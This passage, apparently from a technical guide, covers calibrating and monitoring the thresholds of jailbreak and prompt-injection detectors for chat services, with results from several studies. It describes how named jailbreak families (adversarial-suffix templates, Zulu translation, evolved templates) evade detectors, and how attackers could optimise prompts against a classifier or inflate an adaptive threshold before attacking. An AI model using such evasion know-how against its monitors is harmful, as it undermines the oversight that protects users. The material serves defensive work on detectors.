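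Zhang and colleagues moved thresholds between VSCBench and MSSBench in both directions, using four layers in each of two models, which gave 16 results. Thresholds set on VSCBench gave false-positive rates of 1.7% to 13.6% on MSSBench, while those set on MSSBench gave rates of 55.0% to 79.5% on VSCBench. They then reset the thresholds with harmless examples from the new collection, which brought all 16 rates to between 4.2% and 5.1%. This was almost guaranteed, because they measured the rates on those same examples.

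The reset did little to improve recall, which averaged between 6% and 14% across the layers. A random score would catch 5% of harmful requests at that false-positive rate. Even thresholds chosen using the correct labels caught at most 15%, while probes trained on the new collection caught 34% to 89%. The transferred probes had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.67, so they needed new training data as well as new thresholds.

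### Curated prompts and real users

The harmless examples used for calibration can differ from real traffic even before anything changes. Tehabsim and colleagues measured the effect on four detectors that use a language model's internal signals:

- MTK compares a prompt's activations with 800 harmless and 800 malicious stored prompts. At each layer, it counts how many malicious examples are closer than the nearest harmless ones, then flags prompts whose pattern of counts is unusual.
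- GradSafe compares gradients, which show how the model's parameters would change in response to a prompt, with those of safe and unsafe examples.
- HiddenDetect looks for signs of refusal in the activations.
- A linear probe learns to separate MTK's harmless and malicious examples.

For comparison, they also tested windowed perplexity, which flags prompts containing stretches of improbable text. They ran all five methods on four open chat models (Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B) and twelve families of jailbreaks. The families included translations into Zulu, persuasive rewording, and requests split into innocent-looking parts.

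The first thresholds were set for a 5% false-positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. With these thresholds, MTK's false-positive rate on harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which come from real chatbot users, was 11.6% to 27.2%, depending on the model. The linear probe, GradSafe and windowed perplexity also exceeded 5% on all four models, and HiddenDetect did so on three. On WildChat, another collection from real users, the same thresholds produced false-positive rates above 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model.

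Most of these false-positive rates are too high to be explained by the small calibration set, since chance alone could plausibly have raised a rate only to about 9%. When Tehabsim and colleagues calibrated MTK on an equally small sample from ToxicChat, its false-positive rate was also lower than with the Dolly threshold. A likelier explanation for MTK and the probe is that their stored or training examples also included Dolly prompts. The Dolly prompts used for calibration resembled those examples and got low scores, which made the threshold too low for real users. Operators should therefore avoid calibrating on the same kind of harmless text that is in the reference set.

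Thresholds set on ToxicChat brought MTK's false-positive rate to between 3.2% and 5.4%. But the linear probe, which had caught an average of 77% to 95% of each family with the Dolly thresholds, depending on the model, caught 40% to 71% with the ToxicChat thresholds. Much of its apparent recall with the Dolly thresholds had come from a false-positive rate well above the target.

Some families almost disappeared from view. One of them, called SAA, puts a harmful request into a template and adds a string of text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. These are some of MTK's results with the ToxicChat thresholds:

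| Model | Jailbreak family | AUROC | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 | SAA | 0.918 | 0.2% |
| Llama-2 | SAA | 0.942 | 11.4% |
| Llama-2 | Zulu translation | 0.902 | 3.4% |
| Mistral | AutoDAN (evolved templates) | 0.925 | 10.8% |
| Mistral | SAA | 0.981 | 100% |

An AUROC above 0.9 means that these attacks usually score higher than harmless prompts. But on Llama-3, the top 5% of harmless prompts scored higher than nearly all the SAA prompts, so no threshold within the 5% limit could catch them. On Llama-2, the SAA scores were bunched just below the threshold, so allowing a false-positive rate of 7.6% instead of 5.4% would have raised recall from 11.4% to 100%. When many attacks use the same template, a small change in the threshold can therefore change recall dramatically.

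At a 1% false-positive rate, none of the four internal detectors caught more than 42% of attacks on average, even though the highest average AUROC was 0.96.

The four chat models date from 2023 and 2024, so these percentages don't describe current systems. Some of the detectors were adapted to models that their designers had not released a version for. The attacks were published prompts, and nobody adjusted them to evade the detectors. Attackers who made such adjustments would probably lower recall further.

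### How far can the false-positive rate move?

A simple bound limits the effect of a change in harmless traffic. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. If P is the old distribution of harmless messages and Q the new one, then

e = the largest value of |P(A) − Q(A)| over all events A

One such event is that a message scores at or above the threshold. Its probability is the old false-positive rate under P and the new one under Q, so the rate can rise or fall by at most e as long as the scorer and threshold stay the same.

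Suppose a new kind of message replaces one in 1,000 harmless messages on the chat service, perhaps because of a popular television series about a poisoner. Then e is at most 0.001, so the false-positive rate can rise from 0.05% to at most 0.15%. In the worst case, every message of the new kind triggers a false alert, and the number of false alerts per day rises from 500 to 1,500.

Most changes raise the false-positive rate by much less than the bound allows. Suppose 20% of harmless messages concern medicine and have a false-positive rate of 0.17%, while the rest have a rate of 0.02%. The overall rate is 0.05%. If medical messages grow to 50% of harmless traffic, e is 0.3, so the bound allows a rate of up to 30.05%, but the actual rate is 0.095%.

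The bound can also be used to find the minimum distance between two datasets from a change in rate. MTK's rate rose from about 5% on Dolly to 27.2% on ToxicChat, which implies that the two collections are at least 0.22 apart.

An operator can rarely confirm that e is small enough. It would have to be at most 0.0005 to guarantee that a false-positive rate of 0.05% hasn't more than doubled. With 1,000 examples, even the simpler comparison of score distributions is uncertain by about 0.04 at 95% confidence, by the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. It is easier to count how many new harmless messages exceed the threshold.

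### Harmful messages that don't resemble the examples

No similar bound is useful for recall, because attackers can replace all their messages at once. *Cross-Lingual Jailbreak Detection via Semantic Codebooks* (Alanova, Minko and colleagues, 2026) shows how much recall can depend on the type of harmful message. The codebook is a reference set of 13,811 English prompts, mostly jailbreaks and prompt injections. The filter uses a multilingual embedding model and blocks a message if its highest cosine similarity to a stored prompt reaches the threshold.

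They tested the filter on four public collections, in English and in machine translations into Russian, Chinese and Arabic. These are the main English results:

| Test collection | AUROC | Recall at about a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injections from the same source as the codebook | 0.83 | 25.6% |
| Other prompt injections, mostly standard templates | 0.99 | 91.9% |
| JailbreakBench, with varied harmful requests | 0.62 | 23.0% |
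| Aegis 2.0, with many kinds of unsafe content | 0.62 | 3.3% |

Across all the languages, AUROC on the last two collections was between 0.59 and 0.70. (Another table in the paper gives slightly different values for some of these tests, including 0.72 for JailbreakBench in English.) No threshold made the filter useful on Aegis. The one with the best balance of errors caught 50% of the unsafe English prompts and flagged 29% of the safe ones. Even a shared source didn't guarantee high recall, as the first row shows.

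Alanova and colleagues also report that the filter reduced successful jailbreaks by an average of 96% on the first collection. That result can't come from a threshold with a 1% false-positive rate. In one of the Russian tests, their counts imply that the filter blocked about 492 of 500 harmful prompts, but at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 22%.

Translation caused a smaller problem that recalibration can partly solve. On the first collection, the threshold that gave a false-positive rate near 1% was 0.79 in English and between 0.73 and 0.75 in the other languages. An operator who used the English threshold for every language would flag fewer harmless messages in the other languages than the limit allowed, but would also miss more attacks.

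Adding examples in the language of the traffic can also help. API7, which makes gateway software for language models, tested this in *Calibrate Semantic Screening Guardrails*. With one OpenAI embedding model and English examples, the median score of attacks was 0.487 in English and 0.378 in Chinese. The threshold was 0.43, so more than half of the Chinese attacks fell below it. Adding Chinese examples raised the Chinese median to 0.463. With two of the five embedding models tested, scores differed little between the languages.

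### Changing the reference set

A larger reference set usually needs a higher threshold. When Alanova and colleagues expanded their codebook from a quarter of its prompts to all of them, the false-positive rate on one English test rose from 63% to 80%. Changing the examples can also alter which attacks a detector catches, even after the threshold is recalibrated.

Tehabsim and colleagues tested this by replacing 200 of MTK's 800 malicious examples with prompts in the SAA style. None of these were in the test set. As a control, they replaced the same 200 with ordinary malicious prompts from the original source. They reset the threshold each time and averaged the results over three versions of the reference set:

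| Model | SAA recall: original, control, SAA examples | Average recall on the other 11 families: original, control, SAA examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 4.0%, 0.0%, 70.6% | 61.0%, 55.5%, 56.4% |
| Llama-3 | 0.2%, 0.2%, 100% | 78.5%, 78.9%, 72.7% |
| Mistral | 43.8%, 35.7%, 32.4% | 47.2%, 41.7%, 9.5% |
| Vicuna | 1.1%, 0.9%, 100% | 56.3%, 55.9%, 49.2% |

On Llama-3 and Vicuna, the new examples fixed the gap but lowered recall on other attacks by about six and seven percentage points, respectively. On Mistral, they slightly lowered SAA recall and made the detector nearly useless against all other attacks. This may be partly because MTK flags unusual patterns of neighbours, and new malicious examples change which patterns count as unusual. A filter that uses only the highest similarity would behave more predictably, because adding an example can never lower a message's score. It could still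 lose recall on other attacks if the operator raised the threshold to control false positives.

Random variation in the reference set mattered too. When the researchers redrew the examples for Mistral but kept the same test prompts, SAA recall ranged from 0% to 100%. They also found that three badly formatted prompts in the Llama-2 reference set happened to lie close to SAA prompts, which improved the SAA prompts' ranking. Cleaning up a reference set could therefore unexpectedly weaken a detector. After any edit, the operator needs to recalculate recall for each family of attacks.

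### Replacing the model behind the scores

A threshold is specific to one embedding model. In API7's measurements on the same 40 harmless English prompts, a threshold of 0.55 blocked none with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large and 55% with Google's gemini-embedding-001.

Scores can shift even between versions of the same model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes on the activations of one version of a language model and set a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then applied the same probe and threshold to the next version. In 18 tests covering 16 public updates, the false-positive rate at least doubled in ten, fell by more than half in one, and changed less in the other seven.

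Two updates of Mistral-7B show how different the effects can be:

| | From the base model to the chat version | From chat version 0.1 to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1.0% to 15.1% | about 1% to under 0.1% |
| Recall | 39.6% to 79.1% | 73.8% to 36.5% |
| AUROC | 0.917 to 0.911 | 0.978 to 0.973 |

AUROC barely changed in either case, so an operator who checked only it would have missed both a fifteenfold increase in false alarms and the loss of half the detections.

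Shire and Kim explain most of these changes by shifts in the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores. Suppose the scores follow a bell curve and 1% exceed the threshold. If an update raises the mean by one standard deviation, 9.2% will exceed it. If the update also raises their standard deviation by a fifth, 13.5% will. In a preregistered test, predictions of this kind came within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 57 of 63 cases, including 17 of the 22 where the rate had moved noticeably.

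Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases tested, but it didn't always restore recall. After the first Mistral update, recall at a 1% false-positive rate was 35.1%, down from 39.6%. The stored set also has to be free of harmful prompts. Replacing ten of the 1,000 with the highest-scoring harmful prompts raised the new threshold so much that the probe caught less than 2% of harmful prompts.

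Customers of a hosted service may not control when its model is updated. An unofficial copy of OpenAI's moderation guide says that OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the underlying model, and that policies based on its scores "may need recalibration over time".

### Monitoring for change

The easiest signal to track is the number of alerts. The chat service normally produces about 560 a day, and chance would make this vary by about 24. If a disguise cut recall from 60% to 30%, the service would lose 30 alerts a day. This drop is hard to notice in one day but fairly clear in a weekly average, where the random variation is about 9.

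The alert count can also stay steady because two changes cancel out. Suppose harmful traffic doubles from 100 to 200 messages a day while a new way of disguising messages halves recall from 60% to 30%. The filter still catches 60 harmful messages and raises 500 false alerts a day, so the alert count and precision don't change, but misses rise from 40 to 140.

Adjusting the threshold to keep the alert rate constant can lower recall when harmful prompts become more common. Shire and Kim tested a similar rule after their model updates, using unlabelled traffic to choose a threshold that flagged the same share of prompts as before. It worked well when 1% of prompts were harmful both before and after the update. When the harmful share rose to 5%, harmful prompts made up most of the share to be flagged, which raised the threshold. Recall was then 21% to 32%, compared with 35% to 72% when they reset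 the threshold using only harmless prompts.

Score quantiles give more detail than a count. An operator can record the median, 99th percentile and 99.9th percentile of each day's scores and compare them with those from a reference period. Since 99.99% of the chat service's messages are harmless, these quantiles mostly reflect harmless traffic and the scorer, and they would barely change if all 100 harmful messages were different.

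Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares the distribution of recent scores with that of a reference sample. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. In 87% of 800 simulated streams, the monitor raised an alarm after the stream changed and raised none on a matching unchanged stream. With a window of 100 messages, it took about 40 messages on average to detect the change.

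These were easy conditions, because the streams switched abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. When the new prompts were only a fraction of the traffic, this monitor detected them reliably only if they made up at least 20% of it. In simulations, a method called CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a 4% share after about 930 messages, but that share is still 400 times the chat service's base rate. False alarms became 5.4 times as common when harmless prompts came from several sources, until Leong recalibrated the monitor on similar traffic.

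The most successful attacks may be the hardest to detect. In another of Leong's tests, attackers had optimised 22 prompts to get low scores from one classifier. The scores resembled those of harmless traffic, and the monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs. Llama Guard, a second classifier that the attackers had not targeted, flagged 37 of 49 prompts that the first classifier scored as safe.

Fresh labels are the only direct evidence of the error rates, and the operator can collect them with the sampling methods described earlier. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) shows how to use a model's predictions for every item and correct them with occasional true labels. The operator should also regularly score a fixed set of harmless and harmful test messages. Any change in their scores must come from the software, because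 the messages stay the same. If their scores stay the same while the distribution of live scores shifts, the cause is the traffic.

The best threshold can differ between random samples of the same data, so a new one isn't itself evidence of change. In *GATE AI*, Goehausen and Sousa (2026) chose thresholds for a jailbreak and prompt-injection detector on five such samples. The thresholds ranged from 0.20 to 0.65, while F1 stayed between 98.5% and 98.7%.

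### Conformal methods for changing traffic

Conformal calibration guarantees a false-positive rate only if new harmless messages are exchangeable with the calibration set. Two extensions relax this condition, but each needs more information.

Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble current traffic. Each example's weight is its probability in current traffic divided by its probability in the old traffic. In the medical example above, each medical message would count 2.5 times (0.5/0.2) and each other message 0.625 times (0.5/0.8). The operator would then raise the threshold until the weighted false-positive rate met the limit. This requires no new labels, but it needs accurate weights and assumes that messages with the same content still have the same label.

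The ratios are hard to estimate when they depend on embeddings with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. Leong trained a classifier to tell old messages from new ones and used its output to calculate the weights. For three of the four safety classifiers tested, this classifier separated the two groups perfectly, so every calibration example got the minimum weight. The method then had almost no effect and gave no warning. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions helped in a test with real jailbreaks. For Llama Guard, the labels the method allowed included the true one in 88.5% of cases, up from 55.5% and close to the 90% target. However, all the calibration examples were harmless and all the new ones harmful, so this wasn't a fair test of a method that assumes stable labels.

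Adaptive conformal inference, introduced by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, corrects the threshold after each mistake. As *Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (2026) explains, the update is

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (target − error)

where error is 1 after a mistake and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the size of the steps. Suppose the target false-positive rate is 1% and γ is 0.005. One false alarm cuts the working limit from 1% to 0.505%, which raises the threshold. Each harmless message that passes adds 0.005 percentage points, so 99 correct decisions cancel one false alarm. According to *Practical Advantages of Online Conformal Prediction for Data Streams* (2026), the method keeps the long-run error rate on target under any kind of shift. The rate can still be far off for a while, since the guarantee concerns the average over time.

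*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) points out that most online conformal prediction methods assume the true label is available at every step. Some methods need fewer labels. The one in *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), for example, needs them only for a random share of items.

A safety filter's operator has the feedback needed to control false positives but not misses. Reviewing every flagged message shows which flags were wrong, and treating every passed message as harmless introduces very little error when only 0.01% of messages are harmful. Controlling misses the same way would require finding the harmful messages that passed. Attackers could also exploit this method by sending many harmless messages that resemble harmful ones, waiting for the false alarms to raise the threshold, and then sending a real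 attack.

An adaptive threshold can also hide a failing scorer. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) compared fixed and adaptive thresholds on a system that selects possible answers to multiple-choice questions. When the questions became harder for the system, the fixed threshold left out the correct answer 49% of the time, up from 13%. The adaptive threshold kept this miss rate near its 10% target, but only by selecting almost nine of the ten options on average. A filter that adapted to limit misses could similarly flag most of its traffic. The operator therefore needs to track the threshold as well as the error rate it is meant to control.

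### What to do after an update

When the scorer or reference set changes, the operator can limit the damage by working in this order:

1. Keep the old version running and let the new one score the same live messages without acting on them. Record every score along with the version that produced it. API7 warns that recording only would-be blocks can make a threshold set just too high look like a filter that never ran.
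2. Rescore the stored harmless messages and count how many exceed the old threshold. In Shire and Kim's tests, this simple count identified 94% of the updates and layers where the false-positive rate had doubled or halved, and wrongly raised an alarm for 11% of the others. A check based on AUROC identified only 2%.
3. Set a provisional threshold on recent harmless messages that people have checked for hidden harmful ones. Older stored messages are suitable only if they still resemble the traffic.
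4. Measure recall at that threshold for each family of attacks. If an important family has dropped out, moving the threshold won't bring it back within the same false-positive limit. The operator should change the scorer or reference set, or keep the old version.
5. Confirm the false-positive rate on harmless messages that played no part in setting the threshold. Xiao's recalibrated threshold failed at this step when the request templates and email formats were new.
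6. Run the new version as a monitor first, and start blocking only if the alerts match expectations.

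## Which uncertain cases should go to people, and how well do people decide them?

The chat service's two thresholds send 510 messages a day to reviewers, and 20 of those messages are harmful. With perfect reviewers, the service would stop 60 of 100 harmful messages. If the reviewers instead have 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, they uphold 16 flags correctly and about 25 wrongly. The filter also blocks 40 harmful and 10 harmless messages automatically, so the service stops 56 of 100 harmful messages and refuses about 35 harmless ones in total.

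These reviewers are right about 94.4% of the messages they read. Passing all 510 messages without review would be right 96.1% of the time, because 490 are harmless. Review can still be worthwhile if misses do much more damage than false alarms, but only if reviewers have or can see information the score doesn't include.

### What a reviewer can add

A reviewer who saw only the similarity score could do no better than a threshold. Writing about record linkage in 1993, Winkler said that nobody can correctly match two records with missing or contradictory details without finding more information. People were often better than software at these cases. In the other cases, except the most difficult, software did at least as well as people. Even highly trained clerks sometimes made inconsistent decisions.

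Block gives the example of two records, for a Robert J Smith and a Bob Smith, with the same birth date but different addresses. They could belong to one person who has moved or to two people, and studying the records for longer won't show which. Contacting them might, but Elections Canada couldn't afford to. Its clerks were more useful for judging variations in names. Match weights were little help in identifying the pairs that needed this kind of review.

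Software can also have information that a clerk lacks. *Overview of Record Linkage and Current Research Directions* (Winkler, 2006) cites a 1975 study by Newcombe and Smith in which software alone often found duplicates in high-quality lists of people more accurately than software and trained clerks together. The software could calculate how rare each name was in the whole file.

The US Census Bureau greatly reduced its clerical work when it matched the 1990 census against a follow-up survey. Winkler (2001), in *Record Linkage Software and Methods for Merging Administrative Lists*, gives these figures:

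| | Clerks only | 1988 software | 1990 software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 3,000 | 600 | 200 |
| Months | 6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Matched by computer | 0% | 70% | 75% |
| False match rate | 5% | 0.5% | 0.2% |

The first two columns are estimates, scaled up from samples to the size of the 1990 job. Winkler's 2006 paper gives three months instead of six for the 3,000 clerks. According to Winkler (2018), the number of people needed fell from 600 to 200 because of better estimates of the matching probabilities. The 200 were necessary because some forms lacked both a first name and an age. Clerks had to find the missing details elsewhere, and if they couldn't, someone often had to visit the household.

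For a safety filter, the extra information a reviewer has might be the rest of the conversation, the account's history or a specialist's knowledge of chemistry. Reading a user's other messages intrudes further on their privacy, so privacy rules that limit this access can remove much of the benefit of review.

### Two rules for choosing cases

The older rule sends people the cases about which the model is least certain. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces it to papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970. Chow's rule, also called the reject option, is the earlier cost rule with a miss and a false alarm counted as equally bad. If p is the probability that an item is harmful, and c the cost of a review as a fraction of the cost of an error, the rule is

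review if c ≤ p ≤ 1 − c

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the system doesn't need exact probabilities for this. If c is 0.2, the system blocks an item whether p is 0.88 or 0.96, so an error in p matters only if it moves the item across a cutoff.

Chow's rule doesn't consider whether the reviewer will be right. Learning to defer, which researchers first proposed in 2018, does. Let r be the probability that the reviewer would decide this particular item correctly. As *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) explains, the best way to minimise the number of errors is to follow whoever is more likely to be right:

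review if r > max(p, 1 − p)

If a review costs c, the reviewer's advantage has to exceed that cost, so the left side becomes r − c. With a perfect reviewer, r is 1 and the rule becomes Chow's. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) makes the same connection for systems where a second model replaces the reviewer.

For the same c, learning to defer therefore never reviews an item that Chow's rule wouldn't. But if reviewers have time for only a fixed number of items, the two rules can choose different ones. Here are two invented messages:

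| Message | p | Filter's chance of being right | Reviewer's chance of being right | Gain from review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chemistry question | 0.50 | 50% | 55% | 5 points |
| Drug offer in local slang | 0.30 | 70% | 95% | 25 points |

If the reviewer has time for only one case, Chow's rule sends them the chemistry question because the filter is less certain about it. Learning to defer sends them the slang case because they know slang and don't know much chemistry.

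Estimating r is difficult because it requires past decisions by the same reviewers on similar items with known answers. The filter's confidence can also be misleading. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators on seven safety benchmarks and found that, on average, their stated confidence exceeded their accuracy. Human review helped some models far more than others.

Learning to defer, as written here, also treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. For the chat service, it would mean no review at all, since passing the 510 messages unread produces fewer errors than reviewing them. The operator should compare expected costs instead. With the costs used earlier (20 for refusing a harmless message, 10,000 for a miss and 2 for a review), the options for these messages are:

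| Action | Harmful messages passed | Harmless messages refused | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass all | 20 | 0 | 200,000 |
| Review all | 4 | about 25 | about 41,500 |
| Block all | 0 | 490 | 9,800 |

Review by error-free reviewers would have produced a loss of only 1,020, but with these reviewers, blocking everything produces the lowest loss. Review would be the best option only if their recall were above about 96%, or if a miss were between 5 and 104 times as bad as a wrong refusal instead of 500 times. An operator who assumes perfect reviewers when planning a review zone can therefore send people cases they aren't accurate enough to decide.

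### Limited time and a slower model

The 510 reviews take 17 hours a day. If staff can read only 510 a day, chance variation of about 23 in the daily number will create a backlog that they have no spare time to clear. With a backlog of 510, each new message waits a day for a decision. Holding messages until they are reviewed also delays harmless users, but if the service releases them immediately, the harm may happen before the review.

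An operator can use a slower, more accurate model to review uncertain messages before people do. Suppose this model reviews every message that scores between the upper threshold and the lower threshold that gave 90% recall in the base-rate example. That range contains 50 harmful messages and 9,989 harmless ones. If the model forwards 90% of the harmful messages and 3% of the harmless ones, people receive about 345 messages, a third fewer than before, of which 45 are harmful. If people catch 80% of those 45, they block 36, and the service stops 76 of 100 harmful messages instead of 56. Even if the slower model missed 60% of the harmful messages it reviewed, the service would still stop 56.

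The number of false alarms is harder to predict. At a 5% false-positive rate, reviewers would wrongly refuse 15 of the 300 harmless messages. But these 300 are the harmless messages that the slower model rated most dangerous, and they may well mislead reviewers too. At a 25% rate, reviewers would wrongly refuse 75.

A person isn't always the more accurate final judge. In *AI vs. Human Moderators* (2025), professional reviewers had higher F1 scores than every model tested at classifying content unsuitable for advertisers. But on death, injury and military conflict, their recall was only slightly higher than Gemini-2.0-Flash's (0.96 versus 0.95), and models have improved considerably since then.

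### Rare targets

People tend to miss things that seldom appear, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first studied it with visual searches, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* summarises their result. When the share of images containing a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. The effect could matter in the chat service's review zone, because only 3.9% of the messages there are harmful. That share would be 13% with the slower model in place.

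Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common, and they missed a much smaller share of the cancers than the service's radiologists had in routine work. *When experience does not promote expertise* reports that security professionals also fail to detect rare fake IDs, a task similar to deciding whether two records describe the same person.

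*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It distinguished between sensitivity, which is how well people can tell targets from other items, and the criterion, which is how much evidence they need before they report a target. When targets were rare, the criterion became stricter by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, but sensitivity didn't change reliably. Professionals showed no clear difference from novices. The average may be too high, because smaller studies found larger effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

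A change in criterion trades misses for false alarms, much like a change in a filter's threshold. Suppose harmful and harmless messages give reviewers impressions that follow two bell curves with the same spread. If we move the reviewers' criterion by half a standard deviation in each direction, their sensitivity stays the same but the results change:

| Criterion | Recall | False-positive rate | Harmful blocked (of 20) | Harmless blocked (of 490) |
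|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stricter | 63% | 1.6% | 13 | 8 |
| Original | 80% | 5.0% | 16 | 25 |
| Looser | 91% | 12.6% | 18 | 62 |

It isn't clear which way a safety reviewer's criterion would move. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift towards a strict criterion when people learned after each decision whether they had been right. In *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of skin-lesion images, the low-prevalence effect disappeared without feedback, with a slight, statistically uncertain shift in the other direction. In some classification tasks without feedback, people start to include milder cases in a category as it becomes rarer. Safety reviewers seldom find out whether they judged a message correctly, so they might become too lenient or too suspicious. Most of these experiments used images, and reading messages may be different.

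### Attempts to improve detection

Asking people to try harder has rarely helped them find rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was inserting bursts of trials in which targets were frequent and searchers received feedback, and this also increased false alarms.

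Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested a version that would be easier to use at work. In the first experiment, 102 participants looked for a letter T among Ls, and the T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary trials. Half the participants also had a block with 50 extra trials, called probes, scattered among the ordinary ones. Every probe contained a T and came with feedback. The probes improved detection in the ordinary trials about as much as a single burst did for the other participants, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

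In a second experiment, 160 participants looked for either a T or an O. When all the probes contained the same letter, participants got better at detecting only that letter. A third experiment tracked the eye movements of 32 people, with 80% of probes containing one letter and 20% the other. Detection rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The probes drew people's eyes towards shapes like the more common letter but didn't make them inspect more items. For a safety filter, this suggests that test messages copied from old jailbreaks would do little to help reviewers notice jailbreaks disguised in new ways.

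Airports already insert images of weapons into X-rays of real bags, mainly to train and monitor screeners. Evidence on whether such test cases improve detection is mixed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did no better than having two people screen each image.

Reviewers may also stop paying attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If the same is true of reading messages, shorter sessions might help more than extra training.

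### Several reviewers for each case

If three reviewers, each with 80% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, vote on each message, and their mistakes are independent, the majority has 90% recall and a 0.7% false-positive rate. The chat service would then block about 18 of the 20 harmful messages and 4 of the 490 harmless ones, but review time would triple to 51 hours a day.

Majority voting increases misses if each reviewer is wrong more often than right. If each reviewer's chance of being right is q, the chance that a majority of three is right is q³ + 3q²(1 − q), which is less than q whenever q is below one half. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, found this effect in data on students who classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or healthy. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individuals missed 51.1%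 of them, and majority votes among seven students missed more.

Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on a platform for labelling medical images. In the unlabelled images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. A third of the images participants saw were test cases with known answers, on which they received feedback. For some participants 20% of the test cases were cancerous, and for others 50%. The balanced test cases reduced misses on the unlabelled images but increased false alarms.

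The researchers also asked some participants for a probability instead of yes or no, and corrected the answers using the test cases. If p is the stated probability, the corrected value f(p) satisfies

log[f(p) / (1 − f(p))] = α × log[p / (1 − p)] + β

The two constants, α and β, are the values that best fit the known answers. For example, if α is 1 and β is 1.1, a stated probability of 30% becomes 56%. When 20% of the test cases were cancerous, groups of nine people voting yes or no missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Correcting each person's probabilities and then the group's average cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. But correcting only the individual probabilities raised misses to over half. An operator who uses this method should therefore correct the final combined judgment and check it against known answers.

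### Disagreement and automation bias

Even careful reviewers may disagree about what counts as harmful. *MUSE* (2026), a platform for testing the safety of language models, had two people label 50 model responses by how far each response complied with a harmful request. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.56 for one way of dividing the labels into two groups and 0.69 for another. If both reviewers chose each answer half the time, a kappa of 0.56 would mean they agreed on 78% of cases. The sample deliberately included many difficult cases, so agreement on ordinary ones would probably be higher. Still, a figure such as 80% recall depends partly on whose labels are treated as correct.

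Reviewers may also accept a flag because a machine raised it, a tendency known as automation bias. Recent experiments on people checking AI safety flags are scarce. The closest comparison is *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), in which five reviewers checked AI-generated product advertisements while seeing an AI judge's findings. They accepted 75% of the judge's findings about errors in how the product appeared. Two people also reviewed 60 of the advertisements without seeing any AI findings, and by their labels only 46% of those findings were correct.

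Some of this difference may come from the AI judge finding real errors that reviewers had overlooked. Reviewers also didn't accept every flag, and rejected 153 of the 187 about pronunciation. An operator can test for automation bias by hiding the score and the reason for the flag from a random half of reviewers and comparing the two groups on cases with known answers. Asking reviewers to record a decision before they see the filter's reason would also keep their first judgment independent of it.

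Repeated exposure can also affect judgment. *Accuracy prompts protect professional content moderators from the illusory truth effect* found that moderators rated headlines they had seen before as more accurate than new ones, whether or not the headlines were true. Prompting moderators to think about accuracy protected against this effect. According to the paper, repeated exposure to problematic content may also harm the moderators themselves, which is a further reason to limit how many messages each person reads.

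### What reviewed cases can teach the filter

Reviewed cases can improve the model that selected them. Larsen and Rubin (2001) developed a method for this in *Iterative Automated Record Linkage Using Mixture Models*:

1. Fit a statistical model to all the pairs and estimate each pair's probability of being a match.
2. Send clerks a set of uncertain pairs.
3. Add the clerks' decisions to the data as known answers and fit the model again.
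4. Classify the remaining pairs, and send more to the clerks if some are still uncertain.

They tested it on five Census Bureau datasets. A clerk's review of one pair could correct that pair and also change the classification of similar pairs that nobody had reviewed.

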